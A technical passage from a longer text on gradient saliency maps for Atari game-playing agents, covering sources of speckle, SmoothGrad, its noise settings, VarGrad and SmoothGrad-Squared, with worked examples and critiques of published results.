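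Shattering is unlikely to be the main problem in the Atari network, which has only three convolutional layers. Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis also applies only before training, and they expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. Shattering is more likely to be the main problem in agents with deeper networks.

### The pattern left by strides

The filter's stride also makes the gradient uneven, and would do so even if no ReLU ever switched. In the first layer of the Atari network, an 8×8 filter moves four pixels at a time. On the backward pass, a pixel therefore receives signals through only four of the filter's 64 weights for its frame. Which four depends on the pixel's position within a 4×4 tile, and neighbouring pixels share none of them.

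*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of a repeating pattern in the gradient. A 2×2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves over a 16×16 image with a stride of 2. The gradient of the summed output is the filter itself, repeated 64 times, so one pixel in every four has a gradient of −1 and the rest have 1. Taking absolute values would hide the pattern in this case, but not if the weights differed in magnitude.

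*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that such patterns are strongest when the filter's width is not a multiple of the stride, because some pixels then fall under more filter positions than others. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 2, some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The Atari network doesn't have this imbalance, since its filters of width 8 have a stride of 4 and those of width 4 have a stride of 2. But Odena and colleagues found that image-generating networks with an even overlap often learn filters that produce similar, milder patterns.

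In an Atari heatmap, any such pattern should repeat every 4 pixels because of the first layer and every 8 because of the second. A simple check is to average the absolute gradient over many frames, separately for each of the 64 positions within an 8×8 tile. If some positions are consistently brighter than others across the screen, part of the speckle is unrelated to the game.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that the architecture can produce this kind of fine-grained noise without any training. In the image classifier ResNet-50, fine detail in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. An untrained copy showed the same jumps, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced them. The standard Atari network has no max-pooling, so this result applies to it only in part. In a separate test on another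 classifier, VGG16, pooling with a stride of 1 produced less fine detail than a stride of 2, and increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

### Saturation, outliers and the colour scale

Saturation makes the speckle more visible but does not create it. It shrinks the derivatives of pixels that matter, as it did for the bright object whose cell already held 99.99% of the weight. When the heatmap is rescaled, the irregular derivatives elsewhere then take up more of the brightness range. Yang and colleagues avoid saturation in the softmax or sigmoid by differentiating the score. However, rescaling the feature lists has an effect similar to saturation, because a location with strong features passes back a weaker gradient.

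Outliers cause the opposite problem. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have much larger derivatives than the rest. If the largest derivative in a map is 50 and most of the others are about 1, rescaling to between 0 and 1 gives most pixels a brightness of about 0.02, and the heatmap looks black apart from a few dots. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile before rescaling. If the 99th percentile is 4, the typical pixel has a brightness of about 0.25.

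On an 84×84 frame, the cap affects roughly the brightest 71 pixels. In the heatmap of a single attention score, at most 1,296 pixels are nonzero, so those 71 make up more than 5% of the visible map. The cap also brightens everything below it, including the speckle. It makes a map easier to read but no more accurate, and brightness can't be compared between maps with different caps.

Whether to take absolute values also depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its surroundings. The sign is useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their data. Games in which every object is brighter than a black background resemble the digits, so keeping the sign may help there.

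### Could the speckle be faithful?

Backpropagation is exact apart from rounding, so the speckle is not a measurement error. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case a smoother map would be less accurate. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that researchers had built many methods on two rival explanations for the noise, switching ReLUs and saturation, without verifying either. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

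Kim and colleagues tested the view that the heatmaps are faithful by covering the top left corner of every training photograph with a 10×10 patch of random noise. The patch contained no information about the correct class, and the trained network was about as accurate as before, but the network's gradient was non-zero across the patch. They concluded that heatmaps can be unfaithful, and proposed that the speckle arises because irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs.

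This shows that a bright pixel need not be useful for the task. The heatmap may still be accurate, because the network may well respond to the patch even though this doesn't improve its performance. The same could happen in a game. If a strip of the screen is always black during training, the agent has no examples from which to learn that changes there are irrelevant. A large derivative in the strip may therefore be a real property of the network and still have no bearing on play.

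Experiments by Herdt and colleagues give some support to the faithful view. They replaced the strided convolutions in several classifiers with smoother downsampling layers, trained to give the same outputs. The checkerboard pattern faded, and accuracy dropped by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then deleted pixels in order of their importance on the heatmap and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. On this test, the smoother networks' heatmaps scored 11.8% worse on average. They think the likely reason is that the stride makes the original networks rely more heavily on some pixels, which would mean the pattern was partly real. But they applied a different attribution method, DeepLift, to hidden layers, so the result is only indirect evidence about plain gradients at the pixels.

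The strongest contrary evidence comes from Muzellec and colleagues, who used gradients to predict how a classifier's output changes when the image changes. Removing the fine detail from the gradient made the predictions only slightly worse, while shuffling the gradient or replacing it with zeros made them much worse. For an infinitely small change, the full gradient is by definition the best linear predictor, so the speckle does describe the network at that scale, but it seems to help little in predicting the effect of larger changes. Changes in Atari games are large, since a moving ball can take a pixel from the background's brightness to the ball's in a single frame.

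## SmoothGrad

A single gradient describes how the target responds to tiny changes, and its fine detail may not hold for changes as large as a moving ball. SmoothGrad replaces it with the average gradient over many slightly different images. Smilkov and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 to address derivatives that fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. Computing the exact average over a neighbourhood with 28,224 dimensions is infeasible, so SmoothGrad estimates it from random samples.

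### The algorithm

For an attention mask, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a target scalar T, a noise level σ and a number of samples n.
2. Draw one random number for each of the 28,224 inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add these numbers to the input.
3. Run the network forwards on the noisy copy as far as the attention layer and compute T.
4. Backpropagate from T to the pixels and keep the gradient with its signs.
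5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise until there are n gradients.
6. Average the gradients pixel by pixel. Only then take absolute values, merge the four frames and rescale the result.

As a formula,

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇T(x + ε₁) + ∇T(x + ε₂) + … + ∇T(x + εₙ)]

where x is the unaltered input, ∇T is the plain gradient of the target and each ε is a fresh set of noise.

The plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and SmoothGrad takes n of each. The noisy copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process many at once, but a recording of 1,000 game steps at n = 50 still takes 50,000 of each pass.

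The noise changes the mask as well as the gradient. If the target is the largest score, different cells may have that score in different copies. The mean then combines the gradients of these cells, weighted by how often each ranked first. This softens the sudden jump in the plain gradient when the top two cells swap ranks. To explain one particular cell, the user should instead pick it on the unaltered image and keep it as the target for every copy.

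### The experiments of 2017

Smilkov and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They expressed the noise level σ as a percentage of the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values. With 50 samples per photograph, they judged that noise of 10–20% best balanced the sharpness of the heatmap with keeping the structure of the image, although the ideal level varied from image to image. With noise at 10%, they saw little change in the heatmaps beyond 50 samples.

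They also inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, the SmoothGrad maps for the two classes were easier to tell apart.

Smilkov and colleagues made all of these judgements by eye. They considered the quantitative evaluation of heatmaps an unsolved problem, so they chose the settings that looked best to them. An observer who expects the highlight to fall on a gazelle will prefer the map that puts it there, even if the classifier also relies on the grass.

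The settings are nevertheless still in use. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses noise of 5–20% and about 50 samples, citing its own trials and the 2017 recommendations. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to game-playing agents with only 20 samples and σ = 0.1.

### What the average converges to

As n grows, SmoothGrad approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the target:

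T_σ(x) = the mean of T(x + ε) over all possible noise ε

This is because the derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the conditions under which this holds, and an ordinary ReLU network meets them. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds an axiomatic account on the same identity. It proves that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average for any n, and that it converges to the blurred gradient as n increases.

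This blurring averages the target's values at neighbouring images. It does not average neighbouring pixels in the heatmap, as blurring a photograph would.

A single unit, ReLU(x − θ), shows the effect. It depends on one pixel x and switches on at a threshold θ, so its plain gradient is 0 below θ and 1 above it. On a noisy copy, the gradient is 1 if x + ε is greater than θ, and SmoothGrad converges to the probability of that event:

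P(ε > θ − x) = Φ((x − θ)/σ)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The result is 0.02 at 2σ below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold, and 0.98 at 2σ above it. Smoothing turns the abrupt step into a slope about 4σ wide.

The pair of ReLUs used earlier to illustrate speckle has a plain derivative of 4 at x = 0.502 and 0 at x = 0.506. With σ = 0.1, the same formula gives a smoothed derivative of 0.064 at both points. The score rises by only 0.016 between the two thresholds, and averaging spreads this rise over the whole neighbourhood.

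Units in a real network depend on many pixels. For a first-layer filter with weights w, the noise in the output has standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The averaged gate is then Φ(output / (σ‖w‖)). SmoothGrad softens the gates in this way but doesn't change the weights, so speckle from irregular weights or from the stride can remain however many samples are averaged.

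The blur can also relieve saturation. If the pixel noise gives a sigmoid cell's score a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, some of the noisy copies have scores on the steep part of the sigmoid, and the average derivative rises from 0.0066 to about 0.025.

### The claim that SmoothGrad does not smooth

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, came to the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. Their Theorem 1 expands the gradient around the unaltered image as a Taylor series and averages each term over the noise. The odd powers of the noise average to zero, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. For large n, this leaves

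SmoothGrad ≈ M + (σ²/2) × (sum of M's second derivatives, one for each pixel) + terms in σ⁴, σ⁶ and so on + R

where M is the plain gradient and R is a remainder. Seo and colleagues argued that any smoothing should appear in this formula as a term of its own. They found no such term and concluded that SmoothGrad is the plain gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives.

But the series is itself the smoothing. Suppose the plain gradient at a pixel varies with the pixel's value x as a wave, sin(kx), where a larger k means a faster wave. Each pair of derivatives multiplies the wave by −k², so the series becomes

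sin(kx) × (1 − σ²k²/2 + σ⁴k⁴/8 − …) = sin(kx) × exp(−σ²k²/2)

Blurring the wave with a Gaussian gives exactly this result. With σ at 10% of the pixel range, a wave that repeats once over the range keeps 82% of its height, while one that repeats ten times keeps about three billionths. The higher-order derivatives cancel the rapid fluctuations, so the presence of these derivatives is not evidence against smoothing.

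The theorem also assumes derivatives that ReLU networks lack. Between switching points, a ReLU unit's gradient is constant and its higher derivatives are zero, so applying the series there gives a SmoothGrad equal to the plain gradient. For the single unit 0.5σ above its threshold, the series gives 1, but the correct value is Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable, but reply that networks can approximate any smooth function. This does not help, because their theorem applies only if the given network is itself smooth. Rounding off the corner of each ReLU would supply the missing derivatives, but these grow as the corner gets sharper. A series cut off after a few terms is then useless unless σ is smaller than the width of the rounded corner.

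If the length of the plain gradient never exceeds h, the Gaussian average of the gradient changes by at most about 0.8h/σ per unit of distance between images. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound of the same form but puts the limit at 0.5h/σ, which is too low. For the target |x − 0.5|, whose gradient is either −1 or 1 (so h = 1), the averaged gradient changes at a rate of 0.8/σ at x = 0.5. The correction doesn't affect the conclusion, because the plain gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches and so has no such limit. The averaged gradient of the single unit changes at a rate of at most 0.4/σ.

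The guarantee applies to the exact average. With n fixed sets of noise, the unit's estimated gradient still changes in steps, but each step has size 1/n instead of 1.

Seo and colleagues are right that SmoothGrad is more than a cleaned-up copy of the plain gradient. It depends on the network's behaviour at nearby images, so it can be large where the plain gradient is zero.

### How much sampling noise remains

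If the single gradients at one pixel have a standard deviation of s across the noisy copies, the mean of n independent gradients has a standard deviation, or standard error, of s/√n. Halving the sampling noise therefore takes four times as many samples. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) relies on the same rule to minimise functions with sharp corners. The variance of its averaged gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples.

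Most heatmaps display absolute values, so this noise appears as brightness. If the true mean at a pixel is zero and the estimate is normally distributed around it, the average absolute value is √(2/π) × s/√n, or about 0.8s/√n, which is why the background is never completely black.

| Samples n | Standard error | Background, absolute values after averaging | Background, absolute values before averaging |
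|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 0.80s | 0.80s |
| 20 | 0.22s | 0.18s | 0.80s |
| 50 | 0.14s | 0.11s | 0.80s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.08s | 0.80s |
| 400 | 0.05s | 0.04s | 0.80s |

Going from 50 to 100 samples lowers the background from 0.11s to 0.08s, a difference that is hard to see. This fits the 2017 observation that little changes beyond 50 samples, but some sampling noise remains. If none of the 1,296 pixels in a cell's window had any effect on average, about 59 of them would still lie more than two standard errors from zero, and rescaling would turn them into bright spots.

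Merging the four frames by taking the largest absolute value makes the background even brighter. If the four derivatives are independent and equally variable, this value averages about 1.46s/√n, compared with 0.8s/√n for a single frame. At n = 20 it is 0.33s, about a third of the spread of a single gradient.

The same n gradients give an estimate of s at every pixel. A program can use this estimate to black out pixels whose average gradient is within two standard errors of zero, which takes some extra memory but no extra passes.

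Yang and colleagues' agent may need more samples than the table suggests. Its backward pass divides by the length of the feature vector at each location, which may be close to zero in an occasional noisy copy. If one copy in 20 returns a gradient 100 times the usual size, it adds five times the usual gradient to the mean. Comparing the mean with the median over the copies would expose such outliers.

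### Absolute values before or after the mean

The last column of the table shows what happens if the program takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. Positive and negative fluctuations can no longer cancel, so the background stays at 0.8s however many samples there are. With n = 50, a pixel whose true mean equals s is about nine times as bright as a background pixel with the same spread if the program takes absolute values after averaging, but only about one and a half times as bright if it takes them before.

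Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad as the average of signed gradients, while Sarpong and Commey take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. Sarpong and Commey also point out that only the signed version is the exact gradient of a blurred model. Comparing two published SmoothGrad maps therefore requires checking whether the code for each takes absolute values before or after averaging.

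One argument for taking absolute values before averaging is that cancellation can also remove a real effect. Suppose the target is |x − 0.5|, so it rises as the pixel becomes darker or brighter than mid-grey. At x = 0.5, the derivative is equally likely to be 1 or −1 on each noisy copy, so the signed mean converges to zero, even though changing the pixel to black or white would raise the target by 0.5. The mean of the absolute values is 1. If a cell responds to any contrast between the ball and its surroundings, whichever is brighter, the ball could therefore be missing from the cell's SmoothGrad map.

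### The noise level on game frames

The effect of a given σ depends on the pixel scale. A σ of 0.1 is 10% of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only 0.04% if they run from 0 to 255. In the second case, the result will be almost the same as the plain gradient.

The usual formula also takes the range from the image itself, as its highest value minus its lowest. In a recording of a game, a bright flash or a dark scene would then change the noise level between steps, which might change the heatmap even if the network's behaviour stayed the same. Using the full range that the image format allows keeps the noise level constant.

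SmoothGrad may work better on Atari games because their backgrounds are flat. Smilkov and colleagues saw the greatest improvement for objects on a uniform background, though they did not know why. One possible explanation is that many filters respond to contrast, so their output is close to zero on a flat area. Their ReLUs would then be near the switching point, where the plain gradient is least stable and averaging removes the most noise.

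Noise gives a flat background a texture the agent never encountered in training, so the agent's response may be arbitrary. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training also made heatmaps clearer, and that combining it with SmoothGrad made them clearer than either did alone. Such training would make the noisy copies familiar to the agent, but it would also produce a different agent from the one under investigation.

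Small objects are another difficulty. In an 8×8 filter over four frames with 256 equal weights of 1/16, a ball that covers two pixels in one frame and is brighter than the background by half the pixel range adds 0.06 to the output. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives that output a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the ball's contribution. If all the weight were on the ball's two pixels, the ball would add 0.71 and remain easy to detect. A suitable noise level therefore depends on the learned filters, and the 10–20% that worked for large objects in photographs may be too much for a game.

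As a simple check, the program can use the forward passes to count how many noisy copies have the same highest-scoring cell as the unaltered frame. If most do not, the average mainly describes the agent's attention in some other situation.

### Pixel values outside the range

Gaussian noise can push pixel values outside the valid range, for example by taking a black pixel below the minimum. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often this happens in 1,000 photographs, with σ at 20% of the range and 50 samples. Every photograph produced out-of-range values, which made up 12.62% of all pixel values.

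The share of noisy values that fall outside the valid range can be much higher in a game. It is only about 1% for a mid-grey pixel at this noise level, but half for a black pixel at any σ, because any negative noise takes the pixel below zero. Setting the negative values to zero keeps the noisy copies valid but brightens a black background by 0.4σ on average, and the mean gradient is then no longer the gradient of the Gaussian-blurred target.

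Zhou, Wang and colleagues propose a variant called AdaptGrad, which gives each pixel its own noise level:

σᵢ = (distance from pixel i to the nearer end of the range) / (√2 × erfinv((1 + c)/2))

Here erfinv is the inverse error function and c is a confidence level, for which they recommend 0.95, making the divisor about 2.24. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise level is 0.22 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.04 for a dark grey pixel at 0.1, and 0 for a black or white pixel.

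This makes AdaptGrad a poor fit for many games. When the background is black, it adds noise only to objects that are not pure white. If the frame contains only pure black and pure white, all the copies are identical and the result is the plain gradient. The heatmap still shows the derivative with respect to each background pixel, but that pixel has the same value in every copy.

The evidence that out-of-range values cause visible noise is also indirect. Zhou, Wang and colleagues define a method's "inherent noise" as its probability of leaving the range, so AdaptGrad has less of it by construction. They point to a photograph of a dog in which specks remain after 100 samples, but ordinary sampling noise would still leave a background of 0.08s after that many samples. AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, its average σ is about 11% of the range,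 while the SmoothGrad maps in their comparison use 20%. A fairer test would include SmoothGrad at 11%, to separate the effect of staying within the range from the effect of adding less noise.

### Noise that resembles motion

The standard procedure adds separate noise to each of the four stacked frames. A background pixel that had the same value in all four frames now flickers, and the difference between its values in any two frames has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 14% of the pixel range when σ is 10%. A filter that responds to changes between frames will respond to this flicker as it would to motion, so the averaged gradient describes the mask while the whole screen flickers.

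Adding the same noise pattern to all four frames avoids this, because a still background remains still. The mean is again an exact gradient of a blurred target, since the derivative and the average can be swapped for any noise that doesn't depend on the image. But shared noise barely disturbs the motion filters, so it does little to average out the fluctuations they cause. Computing both versions for a few frames would show whether the choice matters for a given agent.

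In a video, the sampling noise flickers if the program draws new random numbers at every step, so a viewer can recognise it as noise. If the program reuses the same random numbers, the sampling noise may stay in place and look like a stable feature of the agent.

### Rules for choosing σ

In their axiomatic account, Zhou and colleagues use a confidence level instead of trial and error to set σ. They choose σ so that 90% or 95% of the noise lies between −r and r, where r is the dataset's maximum pixel value minus its mean. They keep n at about 50, again based on how the heatmaps look. For images with a mean brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% rule gives σ = 0.26. For a dark game with a mean of 0.2, it gives 0.41. The rule therefore adds more noise to darker games, even though their pixel values are closer to 0.

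*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) treats smoothing as a trade-off between fidelity to the original gradient and stability, meaning how little the heatmap changes when one training example changes. On this view, the right σ depends on whether fidelity or stability matters more.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains why heatmaps at different noise levels can disagree. Taking a derivative amplifies rapid variation in the network's output, while averaging over noise suppresses it. Together they act as a band-pass filter, most sensitive to variation at a certain frequency. If the target varies with a pixel as sin(kx), its derivative has amplitude k, so the fastest waves dominate the plain gradient. SmoothGrad multiplies that amplitude by exp(−σ²k²/2), and the product is largest for waves that repeat about every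 6.3σ. At a noise level of 2%, the heatmap is therefore most sensitive to variation that repeats over 13% of the pixel range. At 20%, that wavelength is longer than the range itself, and the heatmap mainly shows broad trends.

Changing σ can swap the ranks of two pixels even when the calculation is correct. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that users are tempted to keep whichever setting produces the picture they expected.

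They offer two remedies, both for a variant that averages squared gradients. The first chooses the σ whose filter best matches the range of speeds at which the classifier's output varies. The second, SpectralLens, averages the heatmaps over many noise levels. They tested both on photographs with the ResNet-50 classifier. They use "optimal" to refer to the amount of information extracted, whether or not a person would find it relevant.

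The formula behind the first remedy implies that noise suppresses fast waves in squared gradients too, but a single wave is a counterexample. Under strong noise, the average of the square of k × cos(kx) approaches k²/2. It doesn't fade to zero because squares, like absolute values taken before the mean, are never negative and so can't cancel. The rule may still work as a heuristic, but the band-pass argument is sound only for signed gradients.

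A less ambitious approach is to draw signed SmoothGrad maps of the same frame at several noise levels, such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. With 50 samples each, this takes 200 forward and backward passes. If an object stays bright at all four levels, its brightness doesn't depend on the choice of σ. If it appears at only one level, the network may still respond to it, but the caption should state that level.

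## VarGrad

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but takes the variance of their gradients at each pixel instead of the mean. A pixel is bright if its derivative varies a lot between copies and dark if the derivative stays about the same, however large it is.

### Definition and origin

The first five steps of the SmoothGrad procedure stay as they were and produce n signed gradients. Write g₁ to gₙ for the derivatives at one pixel and ḡ for their mean, which is the pixel's SmoothGrad value. Then

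VarGrad = (1/n) × [(g₁ − ḡ)² + (g₂ − ḡ)² + … + (gₙ − ḡ)²]

If four copies give the derivatives 3, 1, 3 and 1, SmoothGrad is 2 and VarGrad is 1. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, which scales every pixel equally and so doesn't change a rescaled heatmap.

Seo and colleagues write the same quantity as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. A program can therefore compute both maps from one set of passes while storing only two running totals per pixel. This can fail when a derivative is large and steady. If it stays near 1,000 and varies by about 0.1, the true variance is 0.01, but 32-bit numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so the rounding error can exceed the variance. Subtracting the plain gradient from each copy's gradient before adding up the totals avoids the problem without changing the variance.

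The square root of VarGrad estimates s, the spread that determines the sampling noise in a SmoothGrad map. This is a good reason to compute VarGrad even if only the SmoothGrad map will be drawn.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced VarGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a short paper on whether heatmaps change when a network's weights are randomised. They define it in one sentence as "a variance analog to SmoothGrad" and thank Jaime Smith for the idea. They do not explain why the variance of a derivative should indicate which pixels matter. The appendix of the longer paper that replaced this one, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), repeats the definition and cites Seo and colleagues for the theory.

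Adebayo and colleagues define VarGrad for any kind of heatmap, so VarGrad can be computed from either signed or absolute gradients. For the target |x − 0.5| at x = 0.5, which signed SmoothGrad misses, the signed derivatives have a variance of 1 and their absolute values have a variance of 0, so only signed VarGrad shows this pixel. Seo and colleagues analyse the signed version.

### The leading term for a smooth target

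Suppose the target is a smooth function of the pixels. Write Hᵢⱼ for the second derivative that gives the rate at which the derivative at pixel i changes as pixel j changes. With a little noise ε, the derivative at pixel i becomes

gᵢ(x + ε) ≈ gᵢ(x) + Hᵢ₁ε₁ + Hᵢ₂ε₂ + …

The first term on the right is the plain gradient. It is the same on every copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. The noise values are independent and each has variance σ², so the variances of the other terms add up:

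VarGrad at pixel i ≈ σ² × (Hᵢ₁² + Hᵢ₂² + …)

The sum includes every entry in pixel i's row of the matrix of second derivatives, so a pixel can be bright because its derivative changes with its own value or with the values of other pixels.

For the target x₁ × x₂ at the point (0.9, 0.1), the plain gradient is (0.1, 0.9), so the second pixel is nine times as bright as the first in the heatmap. Each pixel's derivative is the value of the other pixel, so VarGrad is the noise variance σ² for both pixels at every point. In this example, VarGrad measures how strongly the two pixels interact.

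Simonyan and colleagues derived their heatmap from a linear classifier, whose second derivatives are all zero. Its VarGrad map is therefore blank for every image, even though its weights rank the pixels perfectly.

### Is VarGrad independent of the gradient?

Seo and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends this calculation to higher powers of the noise. For a smooth target and many samples, they express VarGrad as a sum of squared higher-order derivatives, each multiplied by a power of σ, plus remainders. The plain gradient does not appear in the sum. They conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and unrelated to the ordinary saliency map, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats the claim of independence.

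The claim is correct in a narrow sense. Adding a fixed linear function of the pixels to the target can change the plain gradient by any amount but does not change VarGrad. This holds for every network, smooth or not, because the linear function adds the same constant to all the gradients, which does not change their variance.

Although VarGrad doesn't depend on the gradient's value at the unaltered image, it depends entirely on the gradients nearby, which in a real network tend to be related to that value. The derivative at a pixel is a sum over first-layer units, each contributing its weight on that pixel times the signal that flows back to that unit. A pixel with small weights in every filter will therefore be dark on both the plain gradient map and the VarGrad map.

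The higher-order terms of the theorem also look wrong, because Seo and colleagues leave out the covariances between different odd powers of the noise, such as ε and ε³, and between different even powers. Suppose the plain gradient varies with one pixel as sin(kx), and take x = 0 and σ = 1/k. The exact variance is 0.43. The leading term gives 1, and the theorem's full series gives 1.49, although the variance of a quantity between −1 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The leading term is accurate for small noise. At σ = 0.1/k, it gives 0.0100, and the exact variance is 0.0099.

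### Switching gates in a ReLU network

Theorems 1 and 2 both assume derivatives that ReLU networks lack. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) explains that these networks divide the space of possible images into regions of constant slope. Theorem 2 would therefore predict a variance of zero.

The actual variance comes from noise that carries the image across a boundary between regions, where at least one ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that second derivatives still make sense for these networks if used only inside an average. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) computes such an average by multiplying the gradient on each noisy copy by the noise that produced it, taking the mean and dividing by σ². The result converges to the second derivatives of the blurred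 target, whose gradient is SmoothGrad.

Their formula leads to a version of the leading term that also holds for ReLU networks:

VarGrad at pixel i ≥ σ² × (sum of the squared second derivatives of the blurred target in row i)

The right-hand side is the part of the variance that a linear function of the noise can predict, so it can't exceed the total variance. For a single unit, ReLU(x − θ), exactly at its threshold, the right-hand side is 0.16 and the true variance is 0.25. The remaining 0.09 arises because the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and a linear function can't fit that jump exactly.

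Gates also change how VarGrad depends on the noise level. For a smooth target, halving a small σ cuts VarGrad to a quarter. If the variance comes from gates with evenly spread switching points, halving σ cuts VarGrad only to about half, because the noise crosses about half as many of those points. Comparing the total brightness of two unscaled maps at different noise levels would roughly show whether gates or smooth changes in the gradient cause most of the variance.

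### Four pixels compared

Suppose a pixel affects the target only through one unit, and the derivative is 2 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. If the unit is active in a share p of the noisy copies, the mean derivative is 2p. The mean squared derivative is 4p, so the variance is 4p − (2p)² = 4p(1 − p).

| Share of copies with the unit active (p) | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
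|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain gradient depends only on whether the unit is active on the unaltered image. For p = 0.5, that image lies at the switching point, so the smallest change determines whether the gradient is 2 or 0. For p = 0.1, the unit is off on the unaltered image, but the noise sometimes turns it on.

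VarGrad shows both the pixel with the strongest and steadiest effect and the pixel with no effect as black. It also gives the same value for p = 0.9 as for p = 0.1, although the pixel's average effect is nine times as large in the first case.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 heatmap methods, nevertheless describes VarGrad as a natural extension of SmoothGrad that "further isolates robust structural features". But in the table, the most robust of the four pixels disappears. Sarpong and Commey more accurately write that VarGrad highlights features whose gradient is locally unstable. They also describe SmoothGrad and VarGrad as estimates of the gradient of a blurred model, but that applies only to SmoothGrad. Blurring leaves a linear model unchanged, so the blurred model still has a nonzero gradient, but VarGrad is zero.

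*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists VarGrad among techniques for removing noise, which is also misleading. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes SmoothGrad as filtering out unstable fluctuations in the gradient. A VarGrad map shows only those fluctuations.

### Why the maps look sparse and sharp

Seo and colleagues compared several methods on photographs and found the VarGrad maps "particularly sparse". Much of this sparsity comes from squaring. If the derivatives at three pixels have standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, their variances are 1, 0.25 and 0.01. The third pixel, faint on a map of standard deviations, is almost black on a VarGrad map. Taking the square root of VarGrad before drawing the map undoes the squaring and gives the map the same units as SmoothGrad.

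Losing the steady gradients darkens the map further, because any area where the noise switches few gates goes black. How many gates switch depends on the noise level. Seo and colleagues used σ = 0.025 with 50 samples. If their pixels ran from 0 to 1, this is 2.5% of the range, well below the 10–20% that Smilkov and colleagues recommended for SmoothGrad. At that level, few gates would have been close enough to their thresholds to switch.

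A variance is also never negative, so the map cannot alternate between positive and negative values as a signed gradient does. This makes it easier to merge the four frames of an Atari input, because summing the four variances at a screen position cannot cancel a real effect the way summing signed derivatives can.

Squaring would make any heatmap look sparser, including a map of pure sampling noise. A clean-looking VarGrad map is therefore not by itself evidence that the map highlights the right pixels.

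### SmoothGrad-Squared

A closely related method squares the gradients but doesn't subtract the mean:

SmoothGrad-Squared = (1/n) × (g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) = SmoothGrad² + VarGrad

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) report in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that this variant was unpublished but was the default in the open-source code for SmoothGrad. Someone who ran that code with its default settings may have labelled a map "SmoothGrad" when it was made with this variant.

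In the four cases above, SmoothGrad-Squared equals 4p, which gives 4, 2, 0.4 and 0, so the steady pixel is now the brightest instead of black. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad agree only where the mean gradient is close to zero, which Hooker and colleagues observe is the case for many images. They compare the mean gradient with the mean squared gradient, but these have different units, so multiplying the target by 100 would change the outcome. They should compare the square of the mean with the mean squared gradient. In their examples, both methods mark whole objects, while the other methods spread their highlights more widely. Hooker and colleagues leave this difference unexplained. They found that both methods greatly improved accuracy, whereas Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad.

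The formula also shows how SmoothGrad and VarGrad divide the gradient between them. Suppose the target varies with a pixel as sin(kx). Averaged over all positions along the wave, the squared plain gradient is k²/2, of which

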